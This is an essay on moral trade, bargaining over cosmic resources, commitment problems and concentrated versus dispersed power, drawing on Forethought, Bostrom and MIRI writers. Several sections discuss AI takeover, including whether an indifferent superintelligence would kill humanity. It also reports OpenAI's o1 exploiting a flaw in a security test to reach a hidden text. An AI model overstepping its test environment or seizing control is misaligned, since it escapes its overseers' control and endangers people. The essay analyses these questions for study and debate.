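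A compromise helps people most when they want very little and have almost no chance of winning. Tomasik's example is an egoist who only wants one immortal copy of herself. If she has a one in a billion chance of winning alone, and a compromise has a 90% chance of going through, the compromise makes her 900 million times as likely to get her copy. Negotiating with every such person separately would take a lot of effort, so Tomasik suggests that egoists bargain together, like people on a group insurance plan.

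A few parties might prefer to fight. If someone believes that the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size, half the matter within reach is worth only a quarter as much to them as all of it. A 50% chance of getting all of it is then worth twice as much to them as a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such values are rare.

When one side is more likely to win a conflict, the deal favors that side. In another version of Tomasik's conflict between deep ecologists and animal welfarists, the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning. An outcome worth *w* points out of 100 to the welfarists can be worth at most 100 − *w*²/100 to the ecologists. The Nash solution then gives the welfarists about 34 points and the ecologists about 88, compared with the 20 and 80 they could expect from fighting.

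Both sides also have to roughly agree on the odds. Tomasik asks why two evenly matched bull seals fight over a harem of 100 cows when they could take 50 each and avoid injury. One of his guesses is that they disagree about who would win. If the ecologists and the welfarists each thought they had a 70% chance, both would reject his original compromise, which gives each side 60 points. Overconfidence is less of a danger when one party is satiable and the other is linear, because even if each were 99% sure of winning, both should accept a deal that gave them 99.9% of what they wanted.

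A side that expects to grow stronger may want to wait before compromising. Tomasik thinks the movement to reduce suffering among wild animals could grow, so he wouldn't compromise early for small concessions. But waiting is risky. He gives the example of Groupon, which turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012.

### What keeping the deal costs the winner

Suppose the two sides agreed on a division while they were equally strong, and one then gained control of everything. The table shows what the controller gives up if it keeps the deal. "Satiable" here means wanting one galaxy in total out of 10 billion.

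| | The others are satiable | The others are linear |
|---|---|---|
| **The controller is satiable** | Nothing: each side takes one galaxy, and nearly 10 billion remain | Nothing: the controller keeps one galaxy, and the others take the rest |
| **The controller is linear** | One ten-billionth of its achievable value | Half of its achievable value |

The temptation to cheat is by far the greatest when both sides value resources linearly. The deal also does the least good in that case, since it only avoids the losses from a conflict.

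A satiable controller may still refuse to share the surplus. It has no use for those resources itself, so even a slight dislike of the others' plans could be enough to make it refuse. In an online discussion, *on eating the sun*, one commenter argues that humanity shouldn't dismantle the Sun and probably won't if people stay in power, because most of them will want to live on Earth in their physical bodies. A controller who felt the same way about every other star would leave nearly all of space unused, and total utilitarians would lose almost everything they hoped for.

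The controller might also let people use the surplus but forbid the uses they value most. In his newsletter summary, MacAskill compares this to drug laws. Most rich countries have criminalised MDMA and psychedelics, which a hedonist might consider the best goods that money can buy.

Concern for its own security gives a satiable controller a stronger reason to keep the surplus. If it keeps one galaxy and gives a linear party all the others, the linear party may become strong enough to take the last one. Even a 1% chance of this reduces the controller's expected value by 1% of what it could achieve, and in return it gets only the satisfaction of keeping its word. It could avoid this risk by leaving the other galaxies empty.

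People also disagree about whether a satiable controller would stay satiable. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) suggests that giving a superintelligence a highly satiable goal could be technically easier than aligning it fully with what humans want. He thinks human values are quite satiable too, since we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100 galaxies.

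Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects AI systems with modest goals to be unstable. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he argues that a lazy AI system might build a successor that isn't lazy, just as a lazy person might find it easiest to create hard-working servants. Commercial pressure also works against modest goals. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another.

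Yudkowsky's evidence is a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into software and retrieve a hidden text. The software had failed to start, so the model found a flaw in the test system, started the software itself and had it print the text. This shows persistence at a task, which is different from wanting ever more resources. Still, a system with a modest goal could do a lot of damage if it didn't care what its successors took to achieve that goal.

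Even a controller who gets 99% of their achievable value from the first galaxy, like the person with the 1.01 formula, would keep all the others if nothing else restrained them.

### The commitment problem

James Fearon argued that well-informed states should prefer a settlement to war, but in 1995 he also explained why they sometimes can't reach one. If one state expects to become much stronger, it can't credibly promise not to use that strength later, so its rival may prefer to fight now. Economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson used the same idea to explain why European elites extended the vote in the nineteenth century. Elites who feared a revolution could promise to redistribute wealth, but the poor had little reason to think they would keep the promise once the danger passed. Extending the vote gave the poor a lasting say over taxes.

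A controller that cares only about its own resources will keep a promise if

*pL* ≥ *G*,

where *G* is its gain from breaking the promise, *L* is the loss others can inflict in return, and *p* is the probability that they will. Before the contest is over, *L* could be the cost of a ruinous war. After a complete victory it is close to zero, while *G* is whatever the controller would have given up.

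The temptation to break the deal can be greatest for a side that wins against the odds. Under the unequal deal above, the ecologists get 88 points and the welfarists get 34. If the ecologists win, as expected, they can gain 12 points by breaking the deal, whereas the welfarists could gain 66 if they won.

Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could turn against them if they broke too many promises. Bostrom and colleagues warn that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without support from the public or the wider elite. The regime's members could then keep more of the country's output for themselves. Automation would lower both *p* and *L*, even for a ruler who had not yet won everything.

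### Reasons to comply without punishment

Slight concern for the losers may be enough if they are satiable. Suppose a linear controller values giving them everything they want at a fraction *w* of what it would get from owning all the resources. If they want a share *s* and the controller gives them *x*, up to that share, its total value is

1 − *x* + *wx*/*s*.

Suppose the controller cares *w* times as much about the losers' values as about its own, and the losers need a share *s* of all resources to get everything they want. Each unit of resources the controller gives them takes 1 unit of value from its own plans and adds *w*/*s*. It will therefore give them everything they want if *w* is greater than *s*, and nothing if *w* is smaller. If the losers want one galaxy out of 10 billion, the controller only has to care about their values slightly more than one ten-billionth as much as its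 own. If the losers' values are linear in resources, *s* is 1, so the controller gives them nothing unless it cares about their values more than its own.

This protection disappears if modest wants add up to a large share, as they do when ten billion people each want a galaxy. It also depends on the controller caring about what the losers want. If the controller cares only about whether they survive, it may leave them a single planet, even if it promised them a galaxy.

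A controller that values keeping promises for its own sake can protect linear parties as well. If it considers breaking a promise simply wrong, it will hand over half the galaxies. If it would give up at most 1% of its achievable value to keep its word, it will keep the deals in three cells of the table, but not the deal between two linear parties.

However, a contest for control may favor people who break promises when it suits them, so the winner may be less honest than the average contestant. The winner's values could also change. Tomasik doubts that AI systems would reliably keep their original goals through billions of years of learning. A successor that never made the promise may not feel bound by it.

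With the unbreakable AI-enforced contracts that Forethought hopes for, the parties would not have to rely on the winner's honesty. But a contract can bind the winner only if it takes effect before anyone wins and the system enforcing it is stronger than the winner. That system in effect becomes the controller, and the parties have to trust its design, as with the treaty bots that Bostrom and Shulman describe.

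They could also build the compromise into the first space probes. Tomasik suggests that every probe could carry the same agreed payload, so that no faction could colonise more than its fair share. Nobody would have to hand over galaxies later, because no faction would have sent probes of its own. Both methods depend on timing, because if reliable contracts become possible only when one side has practically won, that side may no longer want to sign.

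The parties could instead hand over power in stages, so that each can still punish the other for cheating. Tomasik notes that even a race to build the first artificial general intelligence has many intermediate steps at which the parties can cooperate or cheat. In Robert Axelrod's tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, the successful strategies never cheated first but did retaliate.

Two factions could, for example, settle space in 100 rounds, with each free to stop cooperating if the other takes too much. A faction that cheats in round 10 risks losing 90 rounds of cooperation, but cheating in the last round risks nothing. If both sides see this coming, they may not trust each other in the second-to-last round either, and so on back to the first. Leaving the number of rounds open helps, but not if a technical breakthrough suddenly gives one side overwhelming power partway through.

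Evidential cooperation, which treats one's own choice as evidence of what similar beings elsewhere will choose, could also give a winner a reason to share. By keeping its promise, it would learn that winners elsewhere are probably sharing with losers who have its values. But this doesn't help when both sides are linear. Suppose parties A and B compete in many separate civilizations, and each wins in half of them. A gets half of the total resources whether every winner shares equally or every winner takes everything, so the two outcomes are equally good by its values. If B is satiable, A gives up one galaxy wherever it wins and gets nearly everything wherever B wins, so A has a strong reason to want all winners to share.

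A controller might also worry that somebody stronger is watching. Bostrom argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning one or more beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They might be distant civilizations, superintelligences, gods or the people running a simulation we live in. If the host has norms about how to treat weaker parties, violating them could have consequences.

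Even a remote risk of loss could justify a very small concession. For example, a one in a million chance of losing 1% of everything is an expected loss of one hundred-millionth of everything. That is 100 times what the controller would lose by leaving one galaxy out of 10 billion to a satiable party, but far too little to justify giving away half the galaxies.

The argument is weaker if the host's norms are unknown. The host might want the controller to serve the host's members instead of the controller's defeated rivals, or might not care about old promises. Bostrom also points out that some prudential reasons to obey such norms may depend on uncertainty that a better-informed civilization might not have. For example, a superintelligent controller might discover that nobody will punish it for breaking them.

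### Would an indifferent superintelligence spare Earth?

Humanity might lose control to an AI system that never promised us anything. The debate over whether such a system would spare us is useful here because it separates how much the system would give up by making a concession from why it would make one.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, also of MIRI, gives several reasons why a superintelligence completely indifferent to humans would kill them. It could use the energy in the biosphere to work faster, which might let it reach some galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range. If it enclosed the Sun to collect its light, the Earth would freeze. It might also want to stop humans from building a rival superintelligence.

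Yudkowsky responds to the objection that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence wouldn't need the Earth's share. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers only about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky, so a superintelligence that let sunlight through to it would give up that fraction of the Sun's output. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault's wealth gives him no reason to spend $77 on a particular goal he doesn't care about. Arnault could make only about 2 billion purchases of that size before running out of money, and there are far more than 2 billion things he could buy.

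Humans might not be able to pay for the sunlight either. Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours to produce 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, while Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps them for Sylvania's hot dogs, they can get the same food for 25 and 45 hours of work. But this assumes that both countries' workers will go on existing. It doesn't show that their labour is worth more than the land and energy that keep them alive, and after people invented cars, the work of many horses was worth less than the hay they ate.

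Christiano agreed that an AI takeover could easily kill billions of people, but replied to Soares that the argument should use numbers. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans, mostly because keeping the Earth habitable would delay it by perhaps a month. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly estimates that the delay would probably be less than a month and that the AI would give up well under a billionth of the resources that AI systems could eventually use.

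Keeping humans alive would take so few of an AI's resources that even a very weak preference for doing so would be enough. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano pointed out that people spend far more than this on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they don't believe in. He saw no good reason to be confident that an AI would care less than that about the civilization that created it. He also thought that surviving humans elsewhere might run simulations of AI systems that wrongly believed they had won, and reward the ones that were kind. An AI that couldn't rule this out would have a small selfish reason to spare people.

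Soares answered that his post was only about an AI that didn't care at all. He thought a real one was moderately likely to care slightly about something similar to humans, but it might then create an altered version of humanity and let the original die. People who set out to preserve nature might likewise redesign it so that animals no longer suffered. He has also argued that making an AI care about humans even slightly, in a way that survives as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it fully. He dismissed evidential cooperation as "mumbojumbo".

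Yudkowsky's comparison with Arnault doesn't refute Christiano, because the two sides mostly agree that sparing humans would take few of a superintelligence's resources. The comparison shows that a superintelligence would also need a motive to spare them, and Christiano claims it would probably have one. Soares has a better reply when he asks whether a superintelligence that cared slightly would care about actual humans and what they want. Neither side has direct evidence about a superintelligence's motives, so near-certainty in either direction is hard to defend.

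Slight kindness might not save people during a struggle for power, when speed and security matter much more. A few days' delay hardly affects the total resources but might decide who gets them. Christiano thought AI systems were more likely to kill people while fighting each other, or while taking over with limited abilities, than through indifference after a complete victory. He put the chance of billions of deaths in an AI takeover closer to 50% than 99%. Another commenter estimated that a misaligned AI that took over would have a 50% chance of killing more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance of killing everyone. Together these imply a one-third chance of human extinction after such a takeover, though the commenter later considered both outcomes notably less likely.

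### If the controller is human

A human controller who wanted all 10 billion galaxies would also lose only a ten-billionth of them by leaving one to everyone else. Some of the dangers are smaller with a human, who would probably want to keep the Sun shining and the air breathable, and would almost certainly care about at least a few other people.

Billionaires' giving also suggests that complete indifference is unusual. Even the 0.06% of his fortune that Elon Musk has given away is six million times the fraction that one galaxy represents. But Musk could choose who received his money, while a ruler who kept the agreement would have to give a defeated rival what the rival was owed. A ruler might be generous to family and supporters and still leave the rival nothing.

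A human ruler may also be driven by revenge, religious hatred or a wish for superiority, motives that a merely indifferent machine would lack. These could make the ruler want the losers to be unhappy. In the formula above, *w* would then be negative, and the ruler would give the losers nothing even if giving took no resources.

Fear of losing power could have a similar effect. Soares worries that an AI would kill humans to stop them from building a rival, and a human dictator could fear that a defeated opponent with a galaxy full of factories would do the same. One commenter on his post replied that even several superintelligent guards for each human would use only a tiny fraction of all resources. Permanent guards could let a dictator or an AI keep defeated people alive, but those people may have much less independence than the deal promised.

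### Promises to share an AI windfall

AI companies have already faced a small version of this problem. The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, would have companies promise in advance to give away a share of any AI profits that are extraordinarily large relative to the output of the world economy. The promise is cheap while such profits are unlikely. If a company has a one in a thousand chance of a windfall and pledges 20% of it, it gives up an expected 0.02% of the windfall. A contract could make the pledge legally binding, but a company that grew large enough might be able to influence the courts or governments meant to enforce it.

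OpenAI made a different promise in 2019, when it created a company, controlled by its original nonprofit, that could take money from investors. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. Any value above the investors' limits would go to the nonprofit. If the company became extremely rich, nearly all the wealth would therefore go to the nonprofit, whose official purpose was to benefit humanity.

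OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would replace this arrangement with ordinary shares, and it completed the change that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and received a stake of about 26%. It also received the right to more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years.

Whether the nonprofit gained or lost depends on how much the company eventually makes. Suppose the old limits would have let investors and employees take $1 trillion before the nonprofit received anything, and leave aside the nonprofit's right to further shares. If the company produced $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old arrangement and would now get $260 billion. If it produced $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion and would now get $2.6 trillion. The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit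 if the company produces less than about $1.35 trillion, and much worse in the extreme case for which OpenAI had designed the cap.

OpenAI dropped the cap before it had become dominant, when it still needed investors, who had reason to prefer ordinary shares, and still had to deal with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The company said that discussions with the attorneys general had contributed to its decision to leave the nonprofit in control. Outside pressure therefore helped protect the nonprofit's control, but not the cap. OpenAI said a cap had made sense when it looked as though one AI project might dominate, but no longer did with many strong companies in the field. By that reasoning, a company that did come to dominate would have to restore the cap when others had the least power to insist on it.

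## Whether the argument favours concentrated or dispersed power

Forethought's case for dispersed power has two premises. The first is that no deal will provide for a value if nobody with bargaining power cares about it. The second is that a small ruling group is less likely than a large one to include anyone who holds the best values, whatever those turn out to be. If power is concentrated, trade may therefore do nothing for those values, even if the rulers keep every promise and trade works well for them.

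Most people may care little about the welfare of digital minds, but if improving it takes few resources, a minority who do care could trade with everyone else for large improvements. Digital minds need such a minority because they may not speak up for themselves. Past movements against slavery and discrimination made progress partly because the victims protested, went on strike and argued their case. Chickens can't do this, and developers could design digital minds that never complain about servitude. If ten people ruled the world and none of them cared about digital minds, nobody would raise the subject.

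In its hopeful case for trade, Forethought assumes that people who together hold at least a millionth of all power would come to hold the correct moral view and use most of their resources to promote it. If everyone had equal power, this would be about 8,000 people today. It could also be 800,000 people who each have a hundredth of the average person's power, or one person with a millionth of all power. The figure defines the case Forethought is considering and isn't an estimate of how many such people there will be.

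Suppose one person in a million holds these values and the rulers are a random sample of humanity. A ruling group of 1,000 then has a 0.1% chance of including such a person. For a group of a million the chance is 63%, and for ten million it is over 99.99%.

But a small group that does include such a person gives them a much larger share of power. On average, the best values get a millionth of all power whatever the size of the group. Whether dispersal helps therefore depends on how much trade can achieve with a small share. Suppose 1% of people hold the best values. If those values are linear and there are no gains from trade, dispersed power achieves 1% of the possible value for certain, while a randomly chosen dictator has a 1% chance of achieving all of it. The two are equally good in expectation. If the values are satiable, dispersed power can achieve nearly 100% of the possible value,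 while a dictator still has little more than a 1% chance of doing so unless dictators with other values are slightly generous.

*How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) argues that the United States should be willing to share the benefits of superintelligence, because 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie. That is true for a country that mainly wants its citizens to be safe and rich, but a country with linear values would be indifferent between the two.

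If contests for power favour people who break promises, a dictator is less likely than a randomly chosen person to hold the best values.

### What a single ruler might do better

Will MacAskill has been surprised by how many people think that a world ruled by one person would have quite a good chance of reaching a near-best future. Some of them doubt that there are objective moral facts. They expect a ruler with enough time and good advice to work out what is valuable, come to want it and succeed in producing it.

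*Beyond Existential Risk* replies with the case of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it. The dictator could also commit their resources in advance to their present aims, so that changing their mind later would make no difference.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a 2026 summary of that paper, argued that we should expect more agreement because some people want to do whatever is right, and would change their aims if they learned they were mistaken. Theorems about rational disagreement suggest that if such people pooled their information, their beliefs about morality would converge. This wouldn't work for someone who simply wants to help chickens and someone who simply wants to help cows. The standard theorems also assume that people start from the same prior probabilities, while Forethought's doubts about convergence are largely about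 people who start from different intuitions. If people did converge, concentrated power would be less dangerous, but this isn't a reason to concentrate power, because a large population would converge as well as a dictator would.

Threats are a better reason to favour concentrated power. A sole ruler has no rival to threaten, while among ten parties there are 90 ways for one to threaten another, and among 1,000 there are nearly a million. These counts exaggerate the danger, since each party in a larger group has fewer resources to do harm with. Forethought adds that a group united by shared goals may be easier to threaten with something all its members hate. It still expects the members to gain from coordinating overall, but people who care mainly about preventing suffering would bear more of the risk and get less of the benefit. Concentrating power doesn't reliably prevent suffering, though,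 because a cruel ruler can cause it without threatening anyone.

Dispersed power can also leave shared goods underfunded. In the earlier example with square root returns, a hundred people gave more to the shared good than a single ruler did, but only if they coordinated. The case for dispersal therefore depends on taxes, and a would-be dictator would be tempted to seize a government strong enough to collect them.

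*How to Make the Future Better* proposes keeping the central authority but dividing control over it. Superintelligence might come from a coalition of democratic countries that balance each other, or from one country with power spread across several companies. Armed forces could buy their AI systems from more than one provider, so that no single company could build in a secret loyalty to one leader. Several branches of government could oversee how the systems are used. The essay also proposes delaying the seizure of resources in space. The Sun gives out about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country that captured much of it could outgrow all the others without attacking anyone.

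Competition between many powers has another possible disadvantage. One commenter in the online discussion *How to make the future better* worried that it would derail philosophical progress, and that humanity might then miss opportunities far more valuable than ordinary trade.

### Voting, trade and taxation

Even without a dictator, a majority can ban what a minority values most, such as the galaxies of bliss that utilitarians want. Suppose ten people in a community of 100 want to do something that each of them values at $50. Each of the other 90 finds it distasteful and would need to be paid $1 to put up with it. A majority vote would ban the activity by 90 to 10, costing the minority $500 of value to spare the majority $90 of annoyance.

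Trade could do better. If the ten supporters pay $18 each, every objector gets $2. Each supporter is then $32 better off than under the ban, and each objector is $1 better off. But if every objector has to consent, one of them could hold out for hundreds of dollars. If a majority is enough, the ten need to buy only 41 votes, and the other 49 objectors get nothing.

A government could instead allow the activity, tax each supporter $18 and pay each objector $2. The result is the same as the successful trade, and nobody can hold out. The objectors should vote for this, since it leaves them $1 better off than a ban. However, the government has to know roughly how much the objectors mind, and they have a reason to exaggerate. Some may also refuse to put a price on something they consider wrong. Taxes do less for a minority that wants public money for its own goods.

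Another approach is to change how votes count. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online post, describes an imaginary parliament to which each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain as though an option with 10% of the votes had a 10% chance of winning, so a bloc with 51% can't ignore the rest, and small blocs have something to trade. The parliament always picks the option with the most votes, but the delegates don't know this. The trick works for one person weighing up theories, but real voters would find out. A community would therefore have to hold an actual lottery and sometimes accept a result that nearly everyone opposed.

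Another problem with voting is that people may use it to show allegiance to a social group, as Forethought notes. Suppose one vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election, and the better policy is worth $10,000 to the voter. Voting for that policy is then worth a tenth of a cent to them, so even a slight wish to please their friends could matter more. In a private trade, people who choose the worse option usually bear the loss themselves.

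A procedure designed to satisfy people's preferences may also choose a different outcome from one designed to find the right answer. Forethought contrasts maximising preference satisfaction with the Kemeny–Young method, which finds the ranking that disagrees least with the voters' own rankings, pair by pair. Suppose 60 people rate three futures A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and 40 people rate them at 0, 10 and 5. Kemeny–Young puts A first, because 60 of the 100 people prefer it to both B and C. The ratings total 600 for A and 940 for B, so a procedure that maximises satisfaction picks B.

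If the votes are guesses about which future is morally best, it makes sense to ignore how strongly each person wants their favourite. But counting guesses won't help if only one person in a million has the right view. A trade could still direct some resources towards what that person values.

Any of these procedures can make a mistake that later generations can't undo. *How to Make the Future Better* therefore recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson argued that every law should lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, began with a temporary agreement, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations for a permanent agreement began five years later. An expiry date would give a minority another chance to overturn a ban, provided the minority still had some power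 then.

### Should someone who expects no agreement seek power?

If other people will never share your values, you might conclude that you should gain as much power as you can. Forethought tests this conclusion by comparing two possible worlds. In the first, beings with different preferences hardly converge at all. In the second, a fairly high fraction of humans, aliens and AI systems would converge under good conditions.

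Many people expect humans to converge with each other but not with aliens or AI systems. Forethought finds this less plausible, because shared human preferences seem too vague to lead people to the same specific view. If people do converge, the cause is probably something about the world, such as better arguments for the correct view, which could lead other beings to it too. Some commenters replied that after reflection they would want other people to get what those people want. Forethought compares this to a six-year-old's confidence that they will be best friends with a classmate forever, since reflection could change everyone enormously.

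Suppose you live in the world without convergence and have a billionth of all power, about eight times the average person's share. The future is on track to be worth one hundred-millionth of what it would be worth to you if you had all the power. That fraction is ten times your share of power because you might influence a major decision or gain from moral trade. If you increase your power a hundredfold, that fraction rises to one millionth.

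In the world with broad convergence, suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the future will achieve 10% of its potential if it does. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 80.001% adds 0.00001 × 0.1, again one part in a million. Raising the share of potential achieved from 10% to 10.0001% adds nearly as much. Forethought thinks a person who devoted their life to either aim could do better than this, and so have more impact than the power-seeker.

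The choice depends heavily on which world you are in. Without convergence, the same improvement in the chance of survival would be worth only 0.00001 × 0.00000001 to you, ten million times less than the hundredfold increase in power. The comparison also leaves out how likely each world is. If the world without convergence is nine times as likely as the world with it, you would have to raise the chance of survival by nine in 100,000 to match the power-seeker.

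On the other hand, the calculation overstates the gain from seeking power because it assumes success. If you have only a one in ten chance of increasing your power a hundredfold, the expected gain is about a tenth as large. You also have to take the power from someone else, so the strategy can't work for everyone who tries it, whereas many people can work together to prevent extinction.

The argument for seeking power applies only to people with linear values. Someone who wants one galaxy out of 10 billion can already get it with a billionth of the bargaining power. MacAskill expects to care less about distant galaxies if there is no convergence. Forethought offers this as a second, much more debatable reason to focus on the world with convergence.

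Forethought admits in a footnote that the argument fails for people who are already extremely powerful. This is the argument's most serious limitation, because it means that it is least able to dissuade the people most likely to become dictators. Suppose someone has 0.01% of all power and could get 1%. Even without the tenfold bonus from influence and trade, this adds about one part in a hundred. To match that in the other world, they would have to raise humanity's chance of survival by about ten percentage points.

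### Futures between near-best and near-worthless

Nick Bostrom has suggested, as a rule of thumb, that people trying to do good impartially should maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a drastic and permanent loss of humanity's potential. This rule, called Maxipok, makes most sense if the future will be either near-best or near-worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this assumption Dichotomy and argues that divided resources make it unlikely.

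Suppose the best use of resources is thousands of times better than almost any other, and the groups that choose it control 30% of the galaxies. If value is proportional to resources and the other groups do no harm, the future achieves about 30% of its potential. That percentage could be anything, depending on how the groups divide the galaxies and whether individuals split their own resources between selfish and moral aims. Raising the better groups' share from 30% to 31% would then be very valuable, even though it wouldn't prevent a catastrophe. If value has a low ceiling, 30% of the galaxies may be enough to reach it, but the other groups could still produce enough suffering to make the future worse.

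The paper divides the effect of any action into two parts:

(*P*′ − *P*)*K* + *P*′(*K*′ − *K*).

Here *P* is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, *K* is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, and *P*′ and *K*′ are the same quantities after the action. For example, a strong world government might cut the risk of extinction from terrorists with biological weapons from 1% to 0%, but make every later period 5% worse through authoritarian control. If the future is worth 1, removing the risk adds 0.01 and authoritarian control subtracts 0.05, so the government does more harm than good. Maxipok would still recommend it. The government would be worth having if the risk it removed were above 5%.

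One commenter on *Against Maxipok* thought that dividing resources among vast numbers of groups would support Dichotomy, because differences between the groups would average out. All futures in which humanity survived would then have similar value, and the main task would be to survive until the division. This is right if the groups choose independently. Suppose there are 10,000 equal groups, each with a 10% chance of using its resources in the best way. The share used well will nearly always be between 9% and 11%. But 10% is far from near-best, and anything that changed all the groups' chances, such as better education or shared AI advice, would change the average. It is less clear whether anyone could do that on purpose, and the commenter expected the average to be difficult to influence.

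Another commenter defended a weaker version of Dichotomy, arguing that most ways of permanently steering civilization away from the best outcomes might leave less than 10% of the value, which would make them existential catastrophes. The commenter accepted that an even split between a civilization that uses its resources well and one that doesn't would be an exception, but thought the weaker claim could still guide many decisions.

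Maxipok may also be easier to agree on. A third commenter thought that the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or decision procedures to make permanent. Anyone who tried to settle those questions without agreement might have to impose an answer on everyone else, which would bring back the concentration of power that dispersal was supposed to prevent.

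In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a reader asked why anyone should aim for a near-best future when Forethought itself expects most attempts to fail. The reader preferred steady improvements to society, and warned that people who miss the narrow target may end up with nothing. But if different groups will control different parts of space, people who try to win a larger share for the best values could fall far short of a near-best future and still make a large part of space go well.
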